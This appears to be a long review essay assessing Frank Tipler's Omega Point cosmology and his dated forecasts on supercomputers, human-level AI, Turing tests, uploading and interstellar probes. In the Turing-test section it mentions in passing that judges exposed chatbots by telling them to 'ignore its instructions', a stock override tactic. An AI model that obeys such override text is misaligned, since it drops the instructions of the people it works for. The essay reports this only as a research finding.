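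Anders Sandberg divided the theory differently. Sandberg (1998), in *Re: The Physics of Immortality*, set out three steps:

1. Under certain conditions, an Omega Point is possible. Sandberg thought people fairly generally accepted this, and joked that the remaining problems were "ordinary cosmological engineering".
2. The universe must have an Omega Point as its boundary condition. He found this a big hypothesis to swallow, but logical and open to refutation.
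3. The beings near the end will be kind and will resurrect everybody. He called this the weak part, which made the rest look silly and which the theory did not need.

His first step was too generous, as he partly acknowledged elsewhere. In their earlier book, Barrow and Tipler estimated that intelligent life would take 10²² years to break up a galaxy. Sandberg pointed out that this is far longer than the scenario allows, because the universe reaches its maximum size after about 10¹⁸ years.

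On the third step, he doubted that altruism would win for good. In some simulations of repeated games, cooperators drive out selfish players, new cheats then exploit the cooperators, and the cycle repeats. With infinite time ahead, there could be infinitely many "wars in Heaven". He also argued that if resurrection takes so few resources that one kind being could do it, as Tipler claimed, then one sadist could resurrect everybody into hell. And he regretted that the hope of being raised at the end of time gives people no reason to seek longer life now, a goal many transhumanists considered urgent.

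The universe also becomes too hot for solid matter long before the end, so minds would have to run in plasma or something stranger. A defender of Tipler, in *Re: omega-point-deity* (2000), argued that nothing in the constants of nature forbids a plasma computer. Sandberg (2000), replying in the same thread, wanted at least a plausible sketch of one, or a theorem implying that complex systems can exist at such energies. He compared Tipler to a space programme that assumes somebody will invent a way to land softly before the ship arrives. Sandberg's objection is fairer than Ellis's flat statement that nothing could store information in such heat, because people have built computers out of very different materials and nobody has shown that plasma is unsuitable. Tipler still has the burden of proof, because he said that minds would run in these conditions.

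Two days earlier, Sandberg had written that he liked Tipler's calculations and that "they were what made me become a transhumanist". He thought Tipler's big mistake, both scientifically and religiously, was to treat the Omega Point as a necessity rather than a possibility. Finney regretted that a new physics paper on the fate of life had not cited Tipler. Another member, Graps (2002), replied in *Re: LANL Abstract* that she had never read Tipler because her friends had told her not to waste her time.

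### The predictions and the measurements

Tipler's most precise predictions were the masses of the top quark and the Higgs boson. He made them in February 1992, before either particle had been found. They came from his plan to slow the universe's collapse with the Higgs field while life moved its information out of ordinary matter. The plan works best if the Higgs boson is as heavy as possible. But if the two particles are too heavy, the equations of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, describe an unstable universe. Tipler therefore predicted the heaviest Higgs boson that stability allows and the top quark mass that goes with it.

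The Particle Data Group, which compiles measured particle properties, gives the Higgs boson's mass as 125.20 GeV in Navas (2025). (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is slightly more than the mass of a proton.) Dispatches from Turtle Island's *The Latest News In Top Quark Physics* (2026) puts the world average for the top quark's mass at about 172.7 GeV.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured | Result |
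|---|---|---|---|
| Top quark mass | 185 ± 20 GeV | About 172.7 GeV | Correct |
| Higgs boson mass | 220 ± 20 GeV | 125.2 GeV | Wrong |
| Hubble constant (km/s per megaparsec) | At most 45 | About 67 to 73 | Wrong |
| Closed universe | Finite, and will collapse | Flat within measurement error, expansion accelerating | Finite size undecided, no sign of collapse |

Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass was a real success. He rightly dismissed a possible sighting from 1988–89 that pointed to 120 GeV. Fermilab's announcement of the discovery in March 1995 impressed Clark, and York mentioned it in his review. But Tipler's predicted range was wide, running from 165 to 200 GeV, and by his own account indirect experiments had already put the mass below 200 GeV. He also overestimated the difficulty of the search, as Fermilab needed only about a third of the collision data he had thought necessary.

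Tipler's prediction of the mass of the Higgs boson, which CERN found in 2012, was wrong by almost five times the margin he allowed. In Prisco (2002), *Interview with Frank J. Tipler (Nov. 2002)*, he had lowered the figure to 190 ± 20 GeV, citing better calculations of stability, but this was still too high by more than three times the margin. The failure also takes away much of the credit for his prediction of the top quark's mass, because he had derived both masses from the same argument. He has since abandoned a central part of that argument. In Horgan (2024), *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he said that he had needed to assume an unusual link between the Higgs field and gravity, which he dismissed as "nonsense".

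The Hubble constant measures how fast the universe is expanding now. Observations of the background radiation give about 67, and observations of supernovae and pulsating stars give about 73. Neither is near 45. A universe like Tipler's needs a low value to be old enough. If space is nearly flat and contains no dark energy, a Hubble constant of 45 gives an age of 14.5 billion years, while 70 gives only 9.3 billion, less than the age of the oldest stars. Tipler conceded to Prisco that this prediction had failed.

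Clark had also counted the evenness of the background radiation in the theory's favour. Tipler's theory required its temperature to vary by less than 6 parts in 100,000, and Clark gave the observed variation as 5 parts in a million. This is weak support, because the limit is twelve times the observed value, and Tipler already knew that value and quoted it in the book.

Astronomers do not know whether space is finite. To leave room for shrinking by a factor of 70 in each of three directions, Tipler wanted a universe that grows to at least 70³, or 343,000, times its present size. If the universe were made only of matter, this would require a density about three parts in a million above the critical value, which separates universes that collapse from those that expand forever. Astronomers can measure the curvature of space only to about two parts in a thousand, so they cannot tell Tipler's slightly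 closed universe from a flat one. The evidence against him comes from how the expansion is changing.

### An accelerating universe

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that distant supernovae were fainter than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion. They concluded that the expansion is speeding up, and cosmologists call the cause dark energy. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, whose density stays the same while matter thins out. Once it dominates, even a finite universe expands forever.

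Tipler first rejected the discovery. Broderick (2000) passed his response on to the Extropians in *Tipler & Omega in an accelerating cosmos*. Tipler wrote that his theory was false if the reports were correct, and that the theory therefore implied the reports were wrong. Finney (2000), replying to Broderick, approved of Tipler sticking to his prediction, because "that is what you have to do with a falsifiable theory".

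Tipler's reason was that endless expansion would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that probabilities always add up to 100% and that a system's present state preserves full information about its past. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes slowly evaporate, and argued that this destroys the information about whatever fell into them. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take about 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. Tipler concluded that, because information cannot be lost, the universe must end before any black hole finishes evaporating.

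Finney (2001), in *Re: Tipler paper*, was not persuaded. Most physicists took the contradiction as a sign that they needed a better theory of gravity. The radiation might carry the information away, for example, or a small remnant of the black hole might keep it. Finney argued that if a theory gives contradictory answers about an event, it is ad hoc to declare that the event will never happen. He added that very small black holes may have formed in the early universe and evaporated long ago, which Tipler would also have to deny. Hawking gave up the premise in 2004, when he announced that black holes do not destroy information. But Tipler was still using the argument when he spoke to Horgan twenty years later.

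By then many on the list no longer expected the collapse. In May 2001, Lee Corbin asked where anybody had debunked Tipler's conjectures. Broderick (2001), in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, replied that the collapse "went away" when the universe turned out to be accelerating, but allowed that new evidence might overturn this too. Clark (2001), in the same thread, reviewed the predictions he had once defended and concluded that Tipler was "not doing very well". Clark was right about the theory but less reliable on the numbers. He thought the Hubble constant was probably closer to 100, and relied on a hint of a Higgs boson at 115 GeV that was never confirmed.

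Some members looked for a smaller version that might survive. Hibbert (2001) asked whether dense islands of matter would do, and Greg Burch, whom Sandberg quotes, suggested engineering the collapse of one region. Sandberg thought the question was still open. But Tipler had already ruled this out in the book, writing that horizons would form if life tried to steer the collapse of anything less than the whole universe. Sandberg also warned in his exchange with Corbin that in an accelerating universe the horizons creep inwards until everything is cut off from everything else.

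Spudboy100 (2000), in *Re: An alternative to the Omega Point?*, had proposed that intelligent life would have to overcome the acceleration, and Tipler came to the same view. By November 2002 he had told Prisco that the evidence for acceleration was very strong and that he should have predicted it. He now explained dark energy as a side effect of the existence of matter. As life spread, it would turn matter into energy, the dark energy would disappear, and the universe would still collapse. Only acceleration that continued forever would refute the theory.

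This rescued the theory but sacrificed the quality that Clark and Finney had admired. Tipler had at first made the whole theory depend on an observation that astronomers could make, and the observation contradicted it. After 2002 the decisive test was in the remote future and depended on what living beings would do.

Distance is also a problem for the new plan. Acceleration carries most galaxies away so fast that no probe from Earth could ever reach them, so our descendants could not convert the matter there. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) accepted that if the universe is accelerating, intelligent life must have evolved several times within the part of it we can see. In 1994 he had believed that no other intelligent life existed. But in 2024 he told Horgan that life from a single source could still engulf the universe by controlling the acceleration. He also admitted that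 most of the book's predictions were wrong, and blamed this on what he called "the worst mistake of my life", expecting the acceleration to happen during the universe's collapse.

Tipler has one more test in progress. He holds that the background radiation consists mainly of a field different from ordinary light, and in 2002 he proposed testing this with a few thousand dollars' worth of microwave equipment. The investor Peter Thiel later paid for an apparatus, and Tipler told Horgan that it always shows the signal he expected. A confirmed signal would be an important discovery about the radiation, but it would not show that living beings can switch off dark energy.

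Astronomers have meanwhile found signs that dark energy may change naturally. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that dark energy seems to be weakening. The statistical significance ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data they included, short of the five that physicists usually want before they claim a discovery. Weakening alone would not make the universe collapse. Dark energy would have to become attractive or, in a closed universe, fade enough for gravity to halt the expansion.

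The physicist Henry Tye and two colleagues explored the first possibility in 2025. In their best-fitting model, the universe collapses about 20 billion years from now. That would be far too early for Tipler, whose probes need 500,000 times as long to occupy even a third of the universe. When Prisco asked Tipler in 2002 about a similar forecast by the cosmologist Andrei Linde, Tipler conceded that his steered collapse probably would not work in that scenario. The slow collapse he wants would require dark energy to fade almost completely in a universe that is very slightly closed. The 2025 results allow this but give no particular reason to expect it.

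## How the dated forecasts stand in December 2026

Tipler's forecasts about technology are easier to check than his cosmology because the dates for most of them have passed or will pass within the next few years.

### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, by timing them on a large set of equations.

| Speed | Tipler's date | Range from his two growth rates | First machine on the list | Listed |
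|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 teraflops | End of the 1990s | 1999 to 2005 | Earth Simulator, Japan | June 2002 |
| 1,000 teraflops | 2002 | 2006 to 2019 | Roadrunner, United States | June 2008 |
| 100,000 teraflops | About seven years after the first | 2013 to 2032 | Summit, United States | June 2018 |

The first forecast was off by two years, or nearly right if measured by theoretical peak speed. Tipler's figure of 100 gigaflops for the CM-5 was closer to that machine's peak than to the 60 gigaflops it reached on the test, and IBM's ASCI White had a peak of 12.3 teraflops in 2000. The second forecast, which he took from a consensus of experts, was off by six years, and the third by about a decade.

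Computers reached all three speeds between the dates his two growth rates give. From 1993 to 2018 the top speed doubled about every fourteen months, which is closer to his fast rate than his slow one. His own arithmetic was more accurate than the experts he trusted instead.

### The desktop brain

Tipler expected a personal computer with the brain's capacity to cost a few thousand dollars by 2030. Consumer hardware reached the necessary speed early. In April 2014 AMD sold a graphics card with two processors, the Radeon R9 295X2, that reached 11.5 teraflops and cost $1,499. Nvidia reached a similar speed with one processor in 2016 for $1,200, and by 2020 Sony's PlayStation 5 offered 10 teraflops for $499.

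These figures are for 32-bit numbers, while the TOP500 test uses 64-bit ones. At 64 bits, even Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 card from 2025, reaches only about 1.6 teraflops. But neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, work well with much less precision. At 4 bits, the same card exceeds 1,000 trillion operations a second, which is the lowest figure that Tipler's firing rates imply for the brain. For this kind of work, the forecast was met about sixteen years early, and desktops trailed supercomputers by twelve years instead of thirty.

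Tipler specified 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. Five large hard disks hold that much and cost roughly $2,000 to $2,500 at 2025 prices, so the forecast is met for storage. It is far from met for working memory, because ordinary desktops take at most about 256 gigabytes, a five-hundredth of the amount.

Tipler probably had storage in mind, because he wrote that machines able to hold 10¹⁵ bits already existed. But in his reply to Searle, he also said that a 10-teraflop computer could search all 10¹⁵ bits in 100 seconds. Searching that much data on five hard disks would take about a day. The desktop computer has the speed and the capacity, but it can't retrieve stored data fast enough, so the forecast as a whole is partly met.

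### Fifteen minutes and several years

Tipler's forecast of human-level intelligence is not due until 2030. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the first program to pass a controlled Turing test with three participants.

Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The judges were students and paid online participants, and they played 1,023 games, half of which had no more than eight messages. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B was picked 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. The rate for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s,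 was 23%.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) also includes a version with fifteen-minute games, added because five minutes is very short. This version had 205 participants and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and won 59% of its games. LLaMa again won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They set no time limit and tested an older model, GPT-4-Turbo. Judges took about fourteen minutes on average and identified the computer in 36 of 37 games. In a comparison game from Turing's original paper, where a man pretends to be a woman, the judges were right only 16 times out of 37.

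Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other models passed because of short time limits, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and judges also identified the computer in the few games that ended within five minutes. The choice of model and its instructions are more likely explanations. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally and in no more than two sentences, and in San Diego GPT-4o, a similar model, did no better than ELIZA when it was not given a persona.

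*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger project, which ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges. Besides conversation, the tasks included captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours.

None of this comes close to the test that Tipler described. He wanted the questioning to last for years, not fifteen minutes, until the machine had shown a personality, "consciousness (and a conscience)". Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass. A two-year test would have to start by the end of 2028 to finish by Tipler's date.

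### Is it already here?

There is a good case that the forecast has come true early. Judges who know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine often pick the machine as the human. Tipler's standard was low enough that, he said, his four-year-old daughter passed easily. Machines can now also do much paid work that she could not have done. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The projects come from many trades, and hardly any single person could do 41% of them to a professional standard.

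The case against starts with the other 59% of projects, which a professional in the right trade would finish and the machine doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the figure for March. But the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models, and a human colleague who failed at three-quarters of an ordinary duty would soon be taken off it.

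The conversations also tested less than Turing had hoped. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the program to ignore its instructions. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He said the models won by making human mistakes and needed people to tell them which character to play.

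Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes three positions. Some people deny that language models have passed the Turing test, some accept that they have passed but deny that this shows intelligence, and others accept that they have passed and that this shows intelligence. Tipler's standard rules out the second position, so for him the only open question is whether the models' behaviour would hold up over years.

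The forecast is not yet due and, by Tipler's own test, not yet met, but it still has a good chance of being met. Performance on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and there is time for much more progress before 2030. Tipler, who named that year in 1994, was much closer than those who said machine intelligence would never arrive.

### What the brain's speed could and couldn't predict

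Getting near the right date doesn't show that the method was sound. Meta has published the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B and what it took to train, so the model can be used to check how good a guide the brain's speed was.

The model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and uses each about once to produce a token, or fragment of a word. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 810 billion operations. A machine running at 10 teraflops could therefore produce about twelve tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up less than a hundredth of Tipler's 10¹⁵ bits. His 10 teraflops was a good guess for the speed needed to run a program that can pass a short Turing test.

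It did not indicate how much computation creating such a program would take. A brain that runs at 10 teraflops for thirty years performs about 10²² operations. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 4,000 times as many, to train LLaMa-3.1-405B. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the computing behind AI models, put the figure for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 50,000 times the brain's thirty-year total. The supercomputer that Tipler expected by the end of the 1990s could have run LLaMa, but would have needed 120,000 years to train it.

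That comparison depends heavily on the figure for the brain. At 1,000 teraflops, LLaMa has done only 40 times as much computing as a thirty-year-old. At Schwartz's upper bound of 100,000 teraflops, the human has done more than the model. A child also starts with wiring shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from random numbers and is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A better way of learning may need much less computation than today's methods.

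The calculation does explain why no program talked like a person for many years after 2002, by which time machines fast enough for Tipler's program existed. His method left out the computation needed for learning. His thirty-year lag between supercomputers and desktops was also wrong, but it happened to leave time for learning, so the two errors partly cancelled.

Tipler was more accurate about how machines would learn. Language models learn the meanings of words from their use, as he expected, but mostly by reading rather than by interacting directly with people and the world.

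### Tipler's later dates

In 2009 Tipler expected human-level AI within two to three decades, or between 2029 and 2039. He wrote that "the 10 teraflop speed of today's supercomputers" was more than enough, although the fastest supercomputer was by then a hundred times faster. He now said that a crucial idea was missing. He gave the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. It can in principle run any program, so it ought to be able to grow into an intelligent one. In practice its patterns get more complicated only up to a point, and nobody knew why.

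Tipler's fallback was for programmers to copy an entire human personality by brute force and run it in a simulated world. He thought this would require a quantum computer, which uses quantum effects to do many calculations at once. Progress in machine intelligence since then has required neither a quantum computer nor a copied personality. He also worried that within twenty years, falling birth rates and a shortage of good physics students might leave too few people to sustain existing technology. In 2026, however, young graduates face a shortage of work.

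He was more definite in an article for Pajamas Media that The Speculist, a blog about the future, quoted. There he predicted programs fully equal to humans by 2030, and gave 2045 as the date of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. (Kurzweil's own date for human-level AI is 2029. His 2045 is for the Singularity, the much larger upheaval that he expects to follow.)

One reader called the whole idea a pipe dream and predicted that by 2030 Tipler would have moved his date to 2050. Another, who had heard such claims for fifty years, said they had always been wrong. The Speculist replied that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine was hopeless too, yet aeroplanes now exist. The reply is fair up to a point, since failed forecasts make the next date less credible without showing that machine intelligence is impossible.

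Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, argued that the known laws of physics guarantee the Singularity, and he repeated this in an interview with Danaylov (2013), *Frank J. Tipler*. That claim has no date, so nothing that happens by 2030 can refute it. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, again gave a date, predicting that by about 2035 desktop computers would match the supercomputers of 2015 and "the hackers of twenty years hence" would solve the programming problem.

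The date therefore slipped by about five years in two decades, a small delay for this field. The reader who predicted that Tipler would move his date to 2050 could still be proved right in the next four years, but the kind of machine dismissed as a pipe dream is already doing paid work.

In the same essay, Tipler argued that nobody should fear the machines. He wrote that they will be born as individuals with a scientific outlook, not as members of a tribe, and that with the whole universe to expand into, they will leave the Earth for good. In 2012 he had gone further and claimed that an ethics built into science would stop AIs from destroying humanity even if they wished to. That claim is hard to accept, since people have practised science for centuries while building weapons. And even if the machines do eventually leave, they could still harm people before then.

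### Uploads

*The Physics of Immortality* gives no separate date for uploading living people, but it does say they will need it for interstellar travel. On page 517 Tipler predicts that "no real human will ever traverse interstellar space", because emulations weigh almost nothing, need little shielding from radiation and can withstand an acceleration of 155 gravities, which would crush a human body. The Pajamas Media article and the 2015 essay later put uploading at roughly the same time as human-level AI, which makes it 2030 or 2035.

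Uploading is far behind Tipler's forecast. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, and researchers have used it to simulate how the fly responds to tastes. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells. A human brain has about a million times that volume, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

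A map of a brain's wiring is also much less than an emulation. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later they still can't emulate everything the worm does. The later dates have not passed, but nothing in the record so far suggests the kind of progress needed to upload a human by 2035, though AI might supply it.

### Constructors and probes

Tipler expected the probe's molecule-sized constructor by 2030. He was encouraged by a 1980 NASA study, which estimated that self-copying robots of ordinary size were twenty years away if somebody funded them. Nobody has built either kind. In 2017, chemists at the University of Manchester made one of the closest things to a molecular constructor, a molecule they could program to assemble any one of four products.

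Atomic memory has advanced a little further. In 2016 physicists at Delft stored about a kilobyte by moving individual chlorine atoms on a cold copper surface. Tipler's 100-gram payload was to hold 10²⁴ bits, more than 10²⁰ times as much. The constructor is not due until 2030, but it will almost certainly not be built by then.

The payload was also meant to grow people from synthetic egg cells. Tipler cited biologists who thought the knowledge to synthesise a single cell could come within thirty years, or by about 2024. Craig Venter's team put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterium in 2010, but nobody has synthesised a fertilised animal egg, so the forecast has failed for Tipler's purpose.

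He expected the first launch by the middle of the century. The best-known project of the kind is Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with $100 million. It was to use a laser of about 100 gigawatts to push sails carrying gram-sized probes to a fifth of the speed of light. The probes would fly past the nearest stars and build nothing. *Scientific American* reported in 2025 that the project was on hold, with most of the money unspent.

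Tipler's cheaper design is even less practical, because it runs on antimatter. He gave the commercial price of antiprotons as about a dollar per billion. At that price a milligram would cost $600 billion, but he was counting on $1 million. His rocket needs about 2 × 10²¹ atoms of antihydrogen. In 2025 the ALPHA team at CERN announced that it had collected 15,000 atoms in under seven hours, much faster than before.

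Even spacecraft that don't need antimatter often launch late. The book mentions a small NASA probe to Pluto, due for launch in February 1999. NASA cancelled it, and its successor, New Horizons, launched in January 2006. The deadline for the star probe is about 2050. A sail without its payload might fly by then if someone funds the laser. But the purpose of the mission was to carry a self-copying machine, which depends on a constructor that nobody knows how to build.
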